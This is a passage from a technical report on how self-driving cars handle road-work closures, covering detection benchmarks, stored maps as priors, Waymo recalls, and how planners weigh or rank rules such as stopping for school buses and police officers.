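| All three | 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.41 / 0.44 | 0.83 / 0.88 |

Xie and colleagues report that training on real recordings from the work zone raised the scores most. After that training, the detectors with lidar did far better than the one with cameras alone. When trained only on the work zone, the lidar detector scored 0.86 for barriers by day and 0.92 by night, while the camera detector scored 0.39 and 0.30. Lidar provides its own light, so its high night score is not surprising. The overall day and night averages are not directly comparable, because the researchers left buses, motorcycles and pedestrians out of the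 night test for lack of examples.

Simulated data were nearly useless alone but helped every detector when added to real data. The detector that used both camera and lidar gained the most. It did no better than lidar alone when trained only on work-zone data, but slightly better when trained on all three kinds of data. Xie and colleagues think its camera half may have had too few training examples, though they didn't test this separately.

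They also compared small versions of two end-to-end planners, UniAD and VAD. The planners received recorded sensor data and predicted the car's path up to two seconds ahead. The researchers measured how far each predicted path was from the human driver's and how often it ran into a labelled object.

| Planner and training data | Path error (day / night) | Collision rate (day / night) |
|---|---|---|
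| UniAD, work zone only | 0.74 m / 0.90 m | 2.14% / 2.19% |
| VAD, work zone only | 0.62 m / 0.94 m | 1.87% / 2.16% |
| UniAD, simulation added | 0.66 m / 0.84 m | 1.17% / 1.65% |
| VAD, simulation added | 0.53 m / 0.83 m | 1.09% / 1.78% |

VAD performed better than the other planner by day and about the same at night. Planned paths were more likely to collide with something further into the future. When the planners were trained only on the work zone, 5% to 6% of their daytime paths had a collision at two seconds. Planners trained only in simulation were off by 7 to 9 metres on the real road.

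Xie and colleagues then let both planners drive in the simulator, where a mistake changes what happens next. The planners' overall scores were 0.65 and 0.63, too close to rank after a single run. UniAD completed more of its routes, while VAD scored better on avoiding infractions.

### What the scores leave out

None of these results shows that the software could recognise a closed lane. WorkIng's nine object classes include only one for work-zone equipment, "barrier", so even a perfect detection score wouldn't show that a detector can tell a cone from a concrete wall, let alone identify which lane the objects close.

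The collision rate is no better for checking whether a planned path enters a closed lane. A path counts as a collision when it crosses the box around a labelled object. A path that passes between two cones into the closed lane crosses no box, so the entries of 18 May could have scored as collision-free. The site also had narrow corridors lined with barriers, which leave less room for this error than widely spaced cones do.

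Entering the wrong lane would increase the path error, but averaging can hide it. At two seconds, VAD's average daytime error was 1.25 metres. The planner could have been about a metre off in every frame, perhaps just from misjudging speed, or perfect in two frames out of three and a whole lane off in the third.

The detection tests also stop at 54 metres ahead. A car at 65 mph covers that distance in under two seconds and would need about 92 metres to stop, under the firm braking assumed earlier for the opposing lane. A detector could therefore get a perfect score on these tests and still find the cones too late for the car to stop before reaching them. The limit suits the German test road better than a Californian freeway, since the test car averaged 67 km/h (42 mph) by day.

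The training and test recordings came from the same work zone. The researchers cut the drives into 50 daytime and 50 night-time segments and kept each segment wholly in training, validation or testing, so that the detector wasn't tested on frames it had trained on. But this doesn't test how well the detector works at a new site, such as one where a crew has set out cones overnight.

A better test would require the software to identify which lanes are open and where each closure begins, from 300 metres away, then 200, then 100. It would include pairs of scenes with almost identical rows of cones, one closing a lane and the other dividing two open lanes. It would also count false alarms, because software that treated every lane marked with cones as closed would never miss a closure, but the car would often get stuck.

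### Whether more data will solve it

Evidence supports collecting more data. Training on work zones raised Ghosh and colleagues' score from about 4 to 30, and adding images from more cities raised accuracy across all the cities by 7.4 points. In WorkIng, detectors trained on general driving improved greatly when they were also given recordings from the work zone. Much more data could still be added, because work zones are scarce in ordinary driving data. Ghosh and colleagues found that work-zone images made up 0.4% of one large dataset and 2.3% of another.

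But work zones vary more than most things a car has to recognise. FHWA's manual states that "Each TTC zone is different" (TTC is temporary traffic control) and calls it impractical to define details adequate for every job. Even the familiar parts vary from place to place. When Ghosh and colleagues trained a detector on one city and tested it on others, it did worse than one trained on all the cities, and a technique meant to close the gap didn't help much. On the lenient measure, the shortfall was 5 points for cones and 21 for vertical panels, the striped boards that crews use where space is tight. Sites also change over time. The day and night drives for WorkIng were about a week apart, and the layout shifted slightly in between.

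Simulation can easily supply some of this variety, since Xie and colleagues can place their layouts on any simulated road, but it is limited to what someone thought to include. Their simulated objects included nothing equivalent to ROADWork's work vehicles, and when they added simulated images to ROADWork's, scores for large objects fell by about 7%. They also have not tested whether a detector or planner trained on one region's work zones can handle another's.

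More data will probably keep making software better at finding cones, including dirty, distant and half-hidden ones. It is less likely to help software recognise closures, because a million more images labelled "cone" would still not record which lane the cones close. Waymo's fleet has driven more than 200 million miles without a driver, far more than any academic dataset covers, and the company still listed failure to recognise the construction zone as a possible cause in May, though its cars may not have encountered many freeway closures in those miles. The data most likely to help are recordings in which someone has marked each lane as open or closed, from enough different sites that the software can't rely on memorising layouts.

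## When the stored map says the lane is open

A self-driving car's stored map lists which lanes are open. The software can rely on this list because it is almost always right, but a road crew can make part of it outdated in an evening.

### What the map contributes

The map holds the permitted connections between lanes, as well as the lanes' positions and directions. For example, a street's right-hand lane might connect to an on-ramp, and the on-ramp to the freeway. To plan a trip, the software searches these connections for a chain of lanes from the pick-up point to the destination. *Trust, but Verify* (Lambert and Hays, 2021) describes one use of such maps as keeping a car on a set of legal "rails".

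Stored lanes are most useful where lane markings are hard to see because traffic has worn them away, snow covers them, or a truck in the next lane hides them. A car that has located itself on the map can still work out which lane it is in. The map also lets the car plan beyond the range of its sensors, so it can start moving right for an exit long before its cameras can read the exit sign.

When a crew closes a ramp, the ramp stays open on the map until someone removes it. The route search can therefore still choose the ramp and give the planner a route through the closure. To keep the car out, the software must then recognise the closure when the car reaches it and abandon the route.

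A car that abandons its mapped route may have no other route it is allowed to take. On 16 April 2024, a Waymo returning to its depot pulled over in a coned-off area at an on-ramp to Highway 101 in San Francisco, and five other Waymos and some human drivers also ended up in the closure. A company spokesperson said in The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024) that the car could not reroute because its only other path was the freeway. Waymo was then using Bay Area freeways only with a human driver on board, so that path was outside the driverless cars' operational design domain.

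### The Phoenix entries of April 2026

One of the six Phoenix entries past ramp-closure signs happened on Saturday, 11 April 2026, and the other five on Sunday, 19 April. In its report to NHTSA, Waymo described the work zones as "pre-planned". The company's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until Waymo introduced measures that included "improved awareness and response to freeway closures".

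Waymo does not mention the stored map in either version of its recall report, so the map's role is an inference, though a reasonable one. The cars drove onto the ramps, which suggests that their routes led there, and a route search would normally avoid a ramp that its data listed as closed. The term "pre-planned" also implies that somebody knew about each closure before the cars arrived. Waymo's remedy includes operational changes to "better identify" pre-planned zones, which suggests that the company had not been identifying them well enough.

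Other explanations fit the same facts. Waymo may have known about the closures but had the wrong times for them, or a car may have turned onto a closed ramp after something else forced it off its original route. Waymo may also keep temporary closures in a separate list that the route search uses. If so, the map could have been correct, since it wasn't meant to include those closures.

Waymo listed both its software and its map as recalled components in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which it submitted after one of its cars hit a utility pole in a Phoenix alley. Cars could hit a pole if the map had no hard road edge beside it and the software underestimated the damage from hitting it. Waymo updated both in all 672 affected vehicles. Its 2026 report did not list the map, which is weak evidence that the company did not consider the map defective this time. The evidence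 is weak because the defect Waymo reported in 2026 was how its cars behaved around work zones, and a missing closure could have contributed to that without being a defect in the map.

ADOT, Arizona's transportation department, had announced several closures in the Phoenix area for 19 April. It would close northbound State Route 51 near Interstate 10 from Friday night until 5 a.m. on Monday, along with every ramp leading to it from Interstate 10 and Loop 202. It would also close eastbound Loop 202 in Chandler for the weekend, and the ramps from Interstate 17 to westbound Loop 101 overnight, starting at 9 p.m. on Sunday. Waymo doesn't name any sites, so nobody outside the company can tell whether its cars entered any of these closures.

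Five entries in one day suggest a shared cause. Driverless cars in one fleet use the same software and map, so they make the same mistakes, whereas human drivers who miss a closure sign usually do so for separate reasons, such as looking at a phone. The operator can also reroute the whole fleet with a single update, but only around closures it knows about, and Waymo's cars continued to enter work zones. California barred driverless Waymos from its freeways in November 2026 after further entries, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

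### The map as a prior belief

In statistics, a prior is the probability given to something before looking at the latest evidence. A stored map works like a prior that the lane is open. This prior is usually right, because most lanes are open most of the time, but that also means the car needs stronger evidence to conclude that a lane is closed.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that a given lane is closed 1 time in 1,000 when a car arrives. The car's sensors then pick up something that is 50 times likelier if the lane is closed than if it is open, perhaps two distant orange shapes and half of a sign. Bayes' rule gives the new odds of a closure:

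odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × 50

The odds of a closure start at 1 to 999 and rise to 50 to 999, a probability of about 5%. If the road agency had published a notice of possible work there, and such notices are right half the time, the odds would start at 1 to 1. The same two orange shapes would then raise them to 50 to 1, a probability of 98%.

Without the notice, the car can still reach high confidence if it finds more evidence. A second clue of the same strength would raise 5% to about 71%, and a third would raise it to 99%. These figures assume the clues are independent. A passing truck that hides the sign probably hides the cones as well, and a second apparent cone adds little if the software can't reliably tell whether either object is a cone.

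A 5% chance of a closure is also enough to act on if the planner weighs the consequences. In the earlier example of opposing lanes, the car had to be more than 99% sure that a lane was open to it, and here it is only 95% sure. Errors arise when an earlier step rounds the 5% down and tells the planner that the lane is open. But a car that acted on every 5% chance would avoid about 20 open lanes for each closed one. With the notice, it would avoid only one open lane for every 50 closed ones.

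Using one figure for all lanes at all times is part of the problem. On the last weekend of June 2026, ADOT scheduled closures on six stretches of freeway around Phoenix, some lasting from Friday night to Monday morning. A driver approaching one of them that Saturday night should have expected a closure, but might have had no reason to a week earlier. Software that starts from the yearly average will greatly overestimate the chance that a lane is open where crews are working.

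The worst case is software that treats the map as certain. The odds of a closure then start at zero, and no evidence can raise them, because evidence multiplies the odds and zero times any number is zero. Lambert and Hays warn that using maps as "hard priors" could lead to confident but incorrect assumptions about the road.

A neural network can learn to rely too heavily on a map without being programmed to. *NavMapFusion* (2025) describes a model that combines sensor data with an ordinary navigation map to build a detailed lane map as the car drives. The model sometimes left out parts of the road that its sensors detected, because the navigation map lacked them. The researchers then deleted lines from the navigation map at random. When each line had more than a 70% chance of deletion, the model did worse than with no navigation map.

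In the study, deleting 10% of the map's lines during training made the model more robust and only slightly reduced its performance when the full map was available. These deletions resemble a map that lacks a road, whereas a closure leaves a lane on the map that traffic can't use. Engineers could try a similar method for closures by training a model on maps that wrongly show some lanes as open.

### Finding out that the map is wrong

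Ideally, cars would detect when the map no longer matches the road. Lambert and Hays, then at the self-driving company Argo AI, built the first public dataset of real changes for this task. They searched thousands of hours of fleet recordings from six US cities and kept 1,043 short drives. More than 200 of these include a real change, such as a repainted lane or a removed crosswalk.

They also measured how often city streets change. In Pittsburgh, nearly 7 in every 1,000 map squares, each 30 metres across, changed within five months, compared with 0.7 in Palo Alto. At any given moment, a car had about a 1 in 18,000 chance of being in a changed square. If a car travels about 30 metres in each square, it would enter a changed one roughly every 340 miles.

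Real changes were too scarce to train on, so the researchers altered accurate maps by deleting a crosswalk, adding a bike lane or turning a double yellow line into a single one. They then trained neural networks to detect whether a map matched the camera's view. The scores below average the accuracy on changed and unchanged scenes, so guessing would score 50%.

| What the model used | Altered maps | Real changes |
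|---|---|---|
| Front camera, labelled road markings and map | 84% | 72% |
| The same, with some inputs randomly withheld in training | 84% | 73% |
| View from above, labelled road markings and map | 91% | 67% |
| Map only, front view | 84% | 54% |

The map-only model received no images of the road, but it did as well on altered maps as the best models using the front camera. It had learned to recognise altered maps from signs such as lopsided crosswalks. Real changes don't leave those signs, so its score on them fell almost to chance. A developer who tested only on altered maps could have wrongly concluded that the model was good at detecting real changes.

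The best model detected 72% of real changes and raised a false alarm on 26% of unchanged scenes. With changes as rare as 1 in 18,000, only about one alarm in 6,500 would be genuine. Lambert and Hays wrote that such a model was still far from accurate enough to use in a car. They also tested it only on changes within 20 metres, a distance a car at 25 mph covers in under two seconds. A detection that late could help correct the map for the next car, but it would leave the car that made it very little time to respond.

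These results are from 2021, and detectors have probably improved since. The dataset also focuses on permanent changes. Lambert and Hays proposed leaving cones, barriers and temporarily closed lanes to the car's ordinary object detection. A ramp closed for one weekend may differ from the map only in the signs and barricades at its entrance, so a model that compares lane lines with the map would not detect the closure.

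More recent methods are designed to repair maps as well as detect changes. *RTMap* (2025) describes cars that locate themselves on a shared map, detect changes such as altered lanes or construction zones, and use their observations to update it. *CleanMAP* (2025) also combines observations from many vehicles to update maps, and includes examples where outdated lane lines were removed and new ones added. Combining observations should reduce false alarms, since one car may misread worn paint that others read correctly.

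Updating the 3D part of a map is harder. *SceneEdited* (2025) pairs outdated and current 3D maps of the same city so that researchers can test methods for updating the old map to match the current one. It describes existing support for such updates as very limited, partly because detecting changes from images often shows roughly where something has changed but not its exact shape.

Sharing observations between cars helps only if one car recognises the closure and the others get the update while the lane is still closed. If a crew works from 9 p.m. to 5 a.m., an update that arrives the next day is too late. In Phoenix, Waymo's cars drove past the signs without recognising them, so they would have had no closure to report.

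### Driving without a detailed map

One response is to give up the detailed map and have the car work out the lanes from its sensors as it drives, so that it doesn't rely on lane positions that may be a month out of date. This also saves a great deal of work. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that to make such a map, people must trace the road's geometry to the centimetre and then check the result, and it calls reliable detection of every local change "still an open problem". The researchers tested on a campus where construction had made some roads impassable, so they couldn't obtain a reference map of that area.

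This argument is strongest for places no company has mapped and for roads whose layout changes often. It is weaker for closed lanes, because systems of this kind usually reconstruct road boundaries, lane dividers and crosswalks, and a closed lane generally still has its boundaries and dividers. A car could draw an accurate, current map of the lanes and still show the closed one as open. To avoid that, it would have to recognise what the cones and signs mean, just as a car with a stored map does.

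Lambert and Hays point out that a map the car builds as it drives cannot include anything hidden from its sensors. *AMap* (2025) gives an example in which the software failed to include a ramp ahead in its map and then planned a dangerous path straight on. An up-to-date stored map would have shown the ramp.

Planners that read the road from sensors still need directions. The work-zone planner from Sahu and colleagues predicts possible paths from sensor data, but in their simulated drives it also received a command to go left, right or straight, based on the destination. In a real car, that command would normally come from a route planned on a map. If the route goes up a closed ramp, the planner will still receive a command to turn towards it at the junction.

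The complaints that Tesla's driver assistance software enters opposing lanes also suggest that relying less on detailed maps does not eliminate the error, though they can't show whether doing so makes it more common.

A car can combine the stored map with current sensor data and use each to correct the other. The map is better evidence for things that rarely change or that sensors detect poorly, such as the permanent direction of a lane on bare asphalt, while sensor data is better evidence for whether that lane is open now. Deciding what to do when they conflict is difficult, and *NavMapFusion* shows that a model trained on both can still give the map too much weight.

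### Closure data from road agencies

Road agencies usually know about planned closures in advance, but they have traditionally announced them in prose. A person can understand ADOT's notice that it would close "all I-10 and Loop 202 ramps" to a freeway. Before a route search can use that notice, somebody has to identify each ramp on the map and attach the right start and end times.

The Work Zone Data Exchange, or WZDx, is a common format for publishing work zone data so that software can read it directly. FHWA's *Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx)* explains that many agencies already had such data, but carmakers and navigation companies found it difficult and costly to use without a shared standard. The agency lists automated driving systems and human drivers among those the format is meant to help.

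A WZDx record describes one stretch of road affected by work. It can list the affected lanes and their types, any restrictions, and whether traffic has to merge or shift sideways. It can also record whether workers are present and, since version 4.0 (December 2021), how confident the agency is in that information. Agencies that don't know the status of each lane may describe the road as a whole. A car can still use such a record as evidence that a closure is more likely, but it has to find out for itself which lane is closed.

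Participation has grown quickly. FHWA listed feeds from five agencies around the end of 2021. U.S. DOT Volpe Center's *Enhanced Work Zone Data Exchange Program Improves Roadway Safety* (2026) counts 40 active feeds as of June 2026, with Idaho, Indiana, Michigan, Illinois and Oregon among the agencies that had added or updated theirs in the previous year. U.S. Department of Transportation's *Work Zone Data Feed Registry* (2026) lists the feeds publicly. They don't cover the whole country, since publishing is voluntary and some feeds come from a single county.

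In 2025 the Institute of Transportation Engineers made the format a formal standard called Connected Work Zones. Colorado was the first state to switch, and Massachusetts and Illinois have since followed. Such changes can cause problems for a while. Version 4.0 of WZDx, for instance, was incompatible with earlier versions, so software written for the old feeds would have needed changes to read the new ones.

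Maricopa County, which contains Phoenix, was an early publisher of work zone data. The federal data catalogue still includes the *Maricopa County Regional Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx) v1.1 Feed Sample*, which uses a version of the format from before 2020. This doesn't show that the April closures appeared in any county feed, or that Waymo was reading one. Scott Moura of the University of California, Berkeley, told Johns after the Bay Area entries that agencies doing highway construction are "actively feeding data into these data exchanges that connect to vehicles". He was describing what the agencies send, and Waymo's recall report doesn't identify the data its cars receive.

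It is hard to judge how accurate the feeds are. The Volpe Center checks them for errors and for compliance with the format, but neither it nor FHWA gives figures for how often a record is late or wrong. A file with no errors in its format can still give the wrong closure times if the crew is running two hours behind schedule. ADOT warns that weather and other factors can change its schedules, and for one closure in June it told drivers to "plan on southbound off- or on-ramp closures in the area at times". That sentence doesn't name the ramps, and converting it into WZDx would not add that information.

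Equipment at the site could make the records more timely. An arrow board that reports its position when a worker switches it on is better evidence of a closure than a schedule drawn up the week before. The National Academies' *Data Integration, Sharing, and Management for Transportation Planning and Traffic Operations* (2025) includes five case studies of agencies using or planning to use smart work-zone equipment as a source for WZDx. The researchers did most of the interviews in 2022 and note that the field is moving fast.

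Neither FHWA nor the Volpe Center reports a trial comparing automated vehicles with and without a feed. Such a trial would be fairly easy to design. An operator could record how often its cars approached a closed lane or ramp in each condition, and how far ahead they responded. The operator would also have to count the unnecessary detours that the feed caused.

A missing record in a feed is more harmful than one that stays up after the crew has gone home. The outdated record causes a needless detour, but with a missing record, the car reaches a real closure without warning. It may be even less prepared than a car with no feed if its software treats a lane's absence from the feed as evidence that the lane is open.

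Suppose the feed in the earlier invented example catches 90% of closures. An unlisted lane then has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being closed, and detecting the same two orange shapes raises that chance to about 0.5% instead of 5%. This calculation is correct if the feed catches 90% of closures on that road at that hour. But crews also close lanes at short notice, after a crash or a burst water main, and a feed built from construction schedules would miss most of those closures. Software that applied the 90% figure to them would underestimate the chance of a closure where the feed is least reliable.

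## Restrictions that are recognised and then outweighed or dropped

A car can drive into a closed lane even when its map lists the closure and its cameras have detected every cone. The planner may give more weight to another danger than to the closure, or the software may stop applying a restriction that is still in force.

Waymo wrote in its report to NHTSA on the freeway entries that its cars might enter construction zones by "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". It didn't name the hazards, which could include a vehicle braking ahead, debris, or a truck drifting over the lane line. It also didn't explain what "prioritizing" meant in the software. It could mean setting the size of a penalty or a place in a ranking, which fail in different ways.

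### How a planner compares paths

Many planners generate a set of candidate paths, each giving the car's position and speed over the next several seconds. They then add up the costs of each path:

total cost = *w*₁ × *f*₁ + *w*₂ × *f*₂ + *w*₃ × *f*₃ + …

Each *f* measures something undesirable, such as collision risk, harsh braking or lost time, and its weight *w* determines how much it counts. The planner chooses the path with the lowest total. Engineers can set the weights by hand or have the software learn them from recordings of people driving. Recordings of ordinary driving contain few closed lanes, so they provide little information about how much a closure should count.

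The planner weighs penalties against each other, which is usually what engineers want. A car should brake a little harder to leave a cyclist more room, for example. But several small penalties can add up to more than a serious one. Suppose entering a closed lane carries a penalty of 200, and staying out of it means hard braking (80), a delay (70) and passing close to a truck (60). Staying out then totals 210, so the car enters the closed lane, although none of the three penalties would outweigh the closure on its own.

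A hard constraint prevents this because it acts as an infinite cost. If it rules out every path, the planner needs a fallback, typically braking to a stop.

A hard constraint also needs a yes-or-no answer, but the car usually has only a probability that the lane is closed. Multiplying an infinite penalty by that probability doesn't work, because 5% of infinity is still infinity and the car would avoid almost every lane. Engineers have to choose a threshold instead, such as banning any lane that is at least 50% likely to be closed. With no other penalty, the planner would then treat a lane with a 49% chance of being closed as fully open. It would be safer to ban lanes above the threshold and give the others a penalty that rises with the probability of closure.

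### A wrong belief or a wrong weight

In this example with invented numbers, a self-driving car is beside a row of cones when the vehicle ahead brakes hard. The car can stay in its lane, with a 2% risk of a collision, or pass between the cones into the next lane. A collision has a penalty of 1,000, so staying has an expected penalty of 2% × 1,000 = 20. Entering the next lane has a penalty of 200, which includes the danger to workers, if that lane is closed, and no penalty if it is open.

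The choice then depends on the probability the software assigns to the lane being closed. At 5%, entering has an expected penalty of 5% × 200 = 10, which is less than the penalty of 20 for staying, so the car enters. At 95%, the expected penalty for entering is 190, so the car stays where it is. The two options have equal penalties at 10%.

More generally, let *p* be the belief that the lane is closed, *C* the cost of entering a closed lane, *r* the estimated risk of a collision from staying, and *K* the cost of a collision. The car enters if

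*p* × *C* < *r* × *K*

An error in any of these numbers can send the car into the closed lane. In the table below, the lane really is closed, the true risk of staying is 2%, and *K* is always 1,000.

| Software's error | Belief in closure | Cost if closed | Estimated risk of staying | Enter / stay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 200 | 2% | 190 / 20 | Stays |
| Misses the closure | 5% | 200 | 2% | 10 / 20 | Enters |
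| Gives closures too little weight | 95% | 20 | 2% | 19 / 20 | Enters |
| Overestimates the danger ahead | 95% | 200 | 20% | 190 / 200 | Enters |

All three failures produce the same manoeuvre when seen from outside the car, but they need different repairs. A car that misses closures needs better recognition, a car that gives them too little weight needs a higher penalty for entering them, and a car that overestimates the danger ahead needs better predictions of other vehicles.

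Even a successful repair may not reveal the cause of the error. Raising the penalty for entering a closed lane from 200 to 2,000 would also keep out the car that missed the closure, because even at the 5% probability it gave the closure, the expected penalty would be 100. But the car would then avoid any lane with more than a 1% chance of being closed. It would sometimes accept a 2% risk of a collision rather than move into a lane that was almost certainly open.

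Engineers need the car's logs to find the cause. These may include the probabilities and penalties the software was using when it made the choice. Engineers can also rerun the scene in simulation without the braking vehicle. If the simulated car still enters the closed lane, avoiding that vehicle was not the reason. Outsiders with enough video could try a weaker version of this test by checking whether cars enter closed lanes when nothing is happening in the open one.

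Waymo's remedy after the Bay Area entries of 18 May addresses both possible causes. According to the report to NHTSA, it improves recognition of freeway construction zones and makes the software "more appropriately prioritize" them over other hazards. Because the remedy combines the two changes, nobody could tell from the cars' later behaviour on the road which one mattered more.

Driving into a closed lane is occasionally the right choice. If the risk of a crash in the open lane really is 20% and the closed lane is visibly empty for a long way, most people would want the car to use the closed lane. Waymo called the prioritisation inappropriate, and so accepted that its cars had not faced such an emergency, at least in the cases where the prioritisation was the cause.

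A flooding defect is a clearer example of a car detecting a danger and responding too weakly. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo wrote that on higher-speed roads its cars "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that they might be unable to cross. The software may have kept the cars moving because stopping on a fast road is itself dangerous. However, low confidence may be part of the cause here too, if the software detected water but could not tell whether it was deep.

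### Ranking the rules

Weights are hard to set because they allow every goal to be traded against the others, including the safety of road workers. Ranking the rules by importance avoids some of these trade-offs. The planner compares two paths on the most important rule, and compares them on the next rule only if they tie. If keeping out of closed lanes ranks above comfort and punctuality, no amount of delay or hard braking can justify entering one. The planner can also always choose a path, even if every path breaks a rule, because it picks the least bad one.

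Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) described a system of this kind in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, and used it on cars at the self-driving company nuTonomy. In a rulebook, each rule scores every possible outcome by how badly it violates that rule. Engineers rank the rules by priority but may leave some pairs unranked. If one path does better on one rule of an unranked pair and another path does better on the other, the rulebook may not rank either path above the other. Engineers therefore don't have to invent an order that neither the law nor ethics supplies, but the software then needs some other way to decide.

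Rulebooks also make it easier to adapt a car to new places. Censi and colleagues worked out which changes to a rulebook preserve the priorities already in it. A company could therefore add a rule such as a state's school-bus law without accidentally reversing the priority order of two existing rules.

Rankings can be slow to compute, because ten rules that a path either keeps or breaks give 1,024 combinations to put in order. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Veer, Leung and colleagues, 2023) showed how to convert a ranking into a single score that standard planning software can optimise. The planner in the paper produced roughly 7 to 10 plans a second.

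A planner that adds up penalties for broken rules can behave exactly like one that follows a strict ranking, provided that each rule is simply kept or broken and its penalty is larger than those of all lower rules combined. With penalties of 8, 4, 2 and 1, for example, breaking only the top rule adds 8, while breaking the other three adds 7. This is one reason why it is unclear from Waymo's statements about priorities which method its planner uses.

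### When a strict ranking makes things worse

Making collision avoidance the top rule can cause the error that Waymo reported. Under a strict ranking, the rule about closures matters only when two paths have exactly the same collision risk, which almost never happens because risk is a continuous quantity. Suppose the software estimates a 0.011% risk for staying in the open lane and 0.010% for using the closed one. A strict ranking sends the car into the closed lane for a difference of 1 in 100,000. With the costs in the earlier example, that difference would count for only 0.01, and a nearly certain closure would easily outweigh it.

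An engineer might try to fix this by treating small differences in risk as ties. That can make the planner's preferences go round in a circle. Say the planner ignores differences of less than 1 percentage point, and compares three paths:

| Path | Collision risk | Distance driven in the closed lane |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0% | 100 m |
| B | 0.6% | 50 m |
| C | 1.2% | None |

When two paths differ only slightly in risk, the planner treats them as tied and ranks the one that spends less distance in the closed lane higher. This puts path B above A, and C above B. But C is 1.2 points riskier than A, which is too large a difference to count as a tie, so the planner ranks A above C. Each of the three paths therefore ranks below another.

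Counting every risk below a fixed level as zero solves this problem. If that level is 1%, A and B tie at zero and C scores 0.2, so the planner chooses B. However, the planner then ignores a risk of 0.99% but puts a risk of 1.01% ahead of everything ranked below it.

Ranking the rules also leaves out how serious each violation would be, which can force a worse outcome. Suppose a mattress has fallen in the open lane, the car can't stop in time, and the closed lane next to it is empty. If keeping out of closed lanes ranks above avoiding objects, the car hits the mattress. Reversing the order solves that case, but the car would then enter a closed lane where a crew is working further along, even to avoid an object that would only scratch its bumper. A human driver would consider the size of the object and the distance to the crew. Engineers can add these details as separate rules, but each new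 rule needs its own place in the order.

A ranked planner can still freeze even if it always has a path to choose. The least bad path may be to stand still, since a stationary car breaks few rules. If the rules against crossing solid lines and entering coned-off areas rank above making progress, a car that meets a badly placed cone could wait in the road until someone moves the cone. Engineers therefore need to add a rule against blocking other traffic and decide which rules it can override. Waymo's cars had features for avoiding such blockages, and in autumn 2025 those features overrode the duty to wait for a school bus.

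### School buses and a change in prediction

In most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus and stay stopped while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. Waymo told NHTSA that its cars sometimes stopped but then moved off because their software determined that they might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, such as a public bus. In the first event Waymo knows of, on 22 September 2025, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on while the stop arm was still out. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the defect but no collisions.

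The software already had features for getting out of the way, but the behaviour appeared only with a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After the release, the software sometimes wrongly classified a stationary car as impeding a bus.

A small calculation shows how a change in prediction could have this effect. Suppose the software assigns a penalty of 100 to impeding a bus and 30 to driving on while the bus's arm is out. If it predicts a 10% chance that the car is impeding the bus, the expected penalty for staying is 10, which is less than 30, so the car waits. If the new prediction method raises that chance to 50%, the expected penalty for staying rises to 50 and the car goes. The penalties were badly set all along, but the mistake didn't show under the old predictions. These figures are again invented, and Waymo hasn't published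 its own.

Engineers who tested only the new predictions could easily have missed this defect, because the predictions might have been more accurate on average and still have caused cars to pass school buses. To catch such a defect, they would need to test the whole car at a stopped school bus after every release, even when nobody had changed the rules about buses. They could also give the planner a false prediction that the car is in the way and check that the car stays stopped.

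Waymo changed the software's priorities so that it no longer ranks moving out of the way above staying stopped for the school bus. A strict order works well here because the two goals seldom conflict seriously. A bus with its stop arm out is waiting for children, so a car that stays stopped hardly delays it. An ambulance stuck behind the car would be a harder case, but even then the car shouldn't drive forward while children may be crossing.

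That order helps only while the software recognises that the stop is in force. NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation after a media report of a Waymo that failed to "stop and remain stopped". The car approached from a side street on the right of the bus and passed in front of it. US school buses carry their stop arms on the left, so the body of the bus could have hidden the arm from the car. A second arm, which keeps children from walking too close to the front bumper, was out and would have been easier to see from that side. It is unclear whether this car was following the priority described in the recall or had missed some of the signals. Waymo's cars kept passing stopped buses after the remedy, so an incorrect priority may not have been the only cause.

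### The officer behind the cross traffic

On 8 May 2026, one of several police officers directing traffic by hand at an intersection signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Passing cross traffic then hid the officer. Once the intersection looked clear, the car drove forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports this sequence from the filing for recall 26E087, which covers 4,488 vehicles.

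A crash report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) probably describes the same collision, although it omits the exact day. According to the report, a Waymo stopped at an intersection in Austin where officers were directing traffic, at 10:01 one morning in May 2026. It moved off at low speed after the cross traffic had cleared, and collided with a southbound passenger car. The report lists a speed of 8 mph, property damage and no injuries.

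This is the clearest documented case of a car recognising an order and then dropping it. Waymo found that its software did not fully maintain an officer's command while the officer was temporarily hidden, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report on the filing in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. Waymo linked no other collision to the defect. Better detection of hand signals would not have helped, because the car had read the signal correctly.

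A gap in the cross traffic is weak evidence that the officer has cleared the car to go. The officer may have stopped the cross traffic to let the car through, or there may just be no more cars coming. At an ordinary intersection, the reason for the gap would matter less, because a green light and a clear road are normally enough to go. Software that no longer accounts for the officer may go back to those ordinary rules.

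Nor does losing sight of an officer say much about whether the order has ended. Suppose officers hold traffic for 30 seconds on average and are equally likely to release it at any moment. If a bus hides the officer for 3 seconds, the chance of a release in that time is

1 − *e*^(−3/30) ≈ 10%

The car should therefore be about 90% sure that it still has to wait. If it learned nothing else, it would need more than two minutes without a view of the officer to be 99% sure that it had been released. Real officers don't follow such a regular pattern, but the car should never treat an officer's order as cancelled just because its view was blocked for a few seconds.

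Waymo sent out new software for this between mid-September and 6 November, as AutoSpies and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* together report. It filed the recall on 19 November, after discussing with NHTSA how its cars should handle manual traffic control. One crash and a later update are too little evidence to tell whether the repair works. A good test would have to hide the officer at different moments and for different lengths of time.

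### The traffic break on Interstate 280

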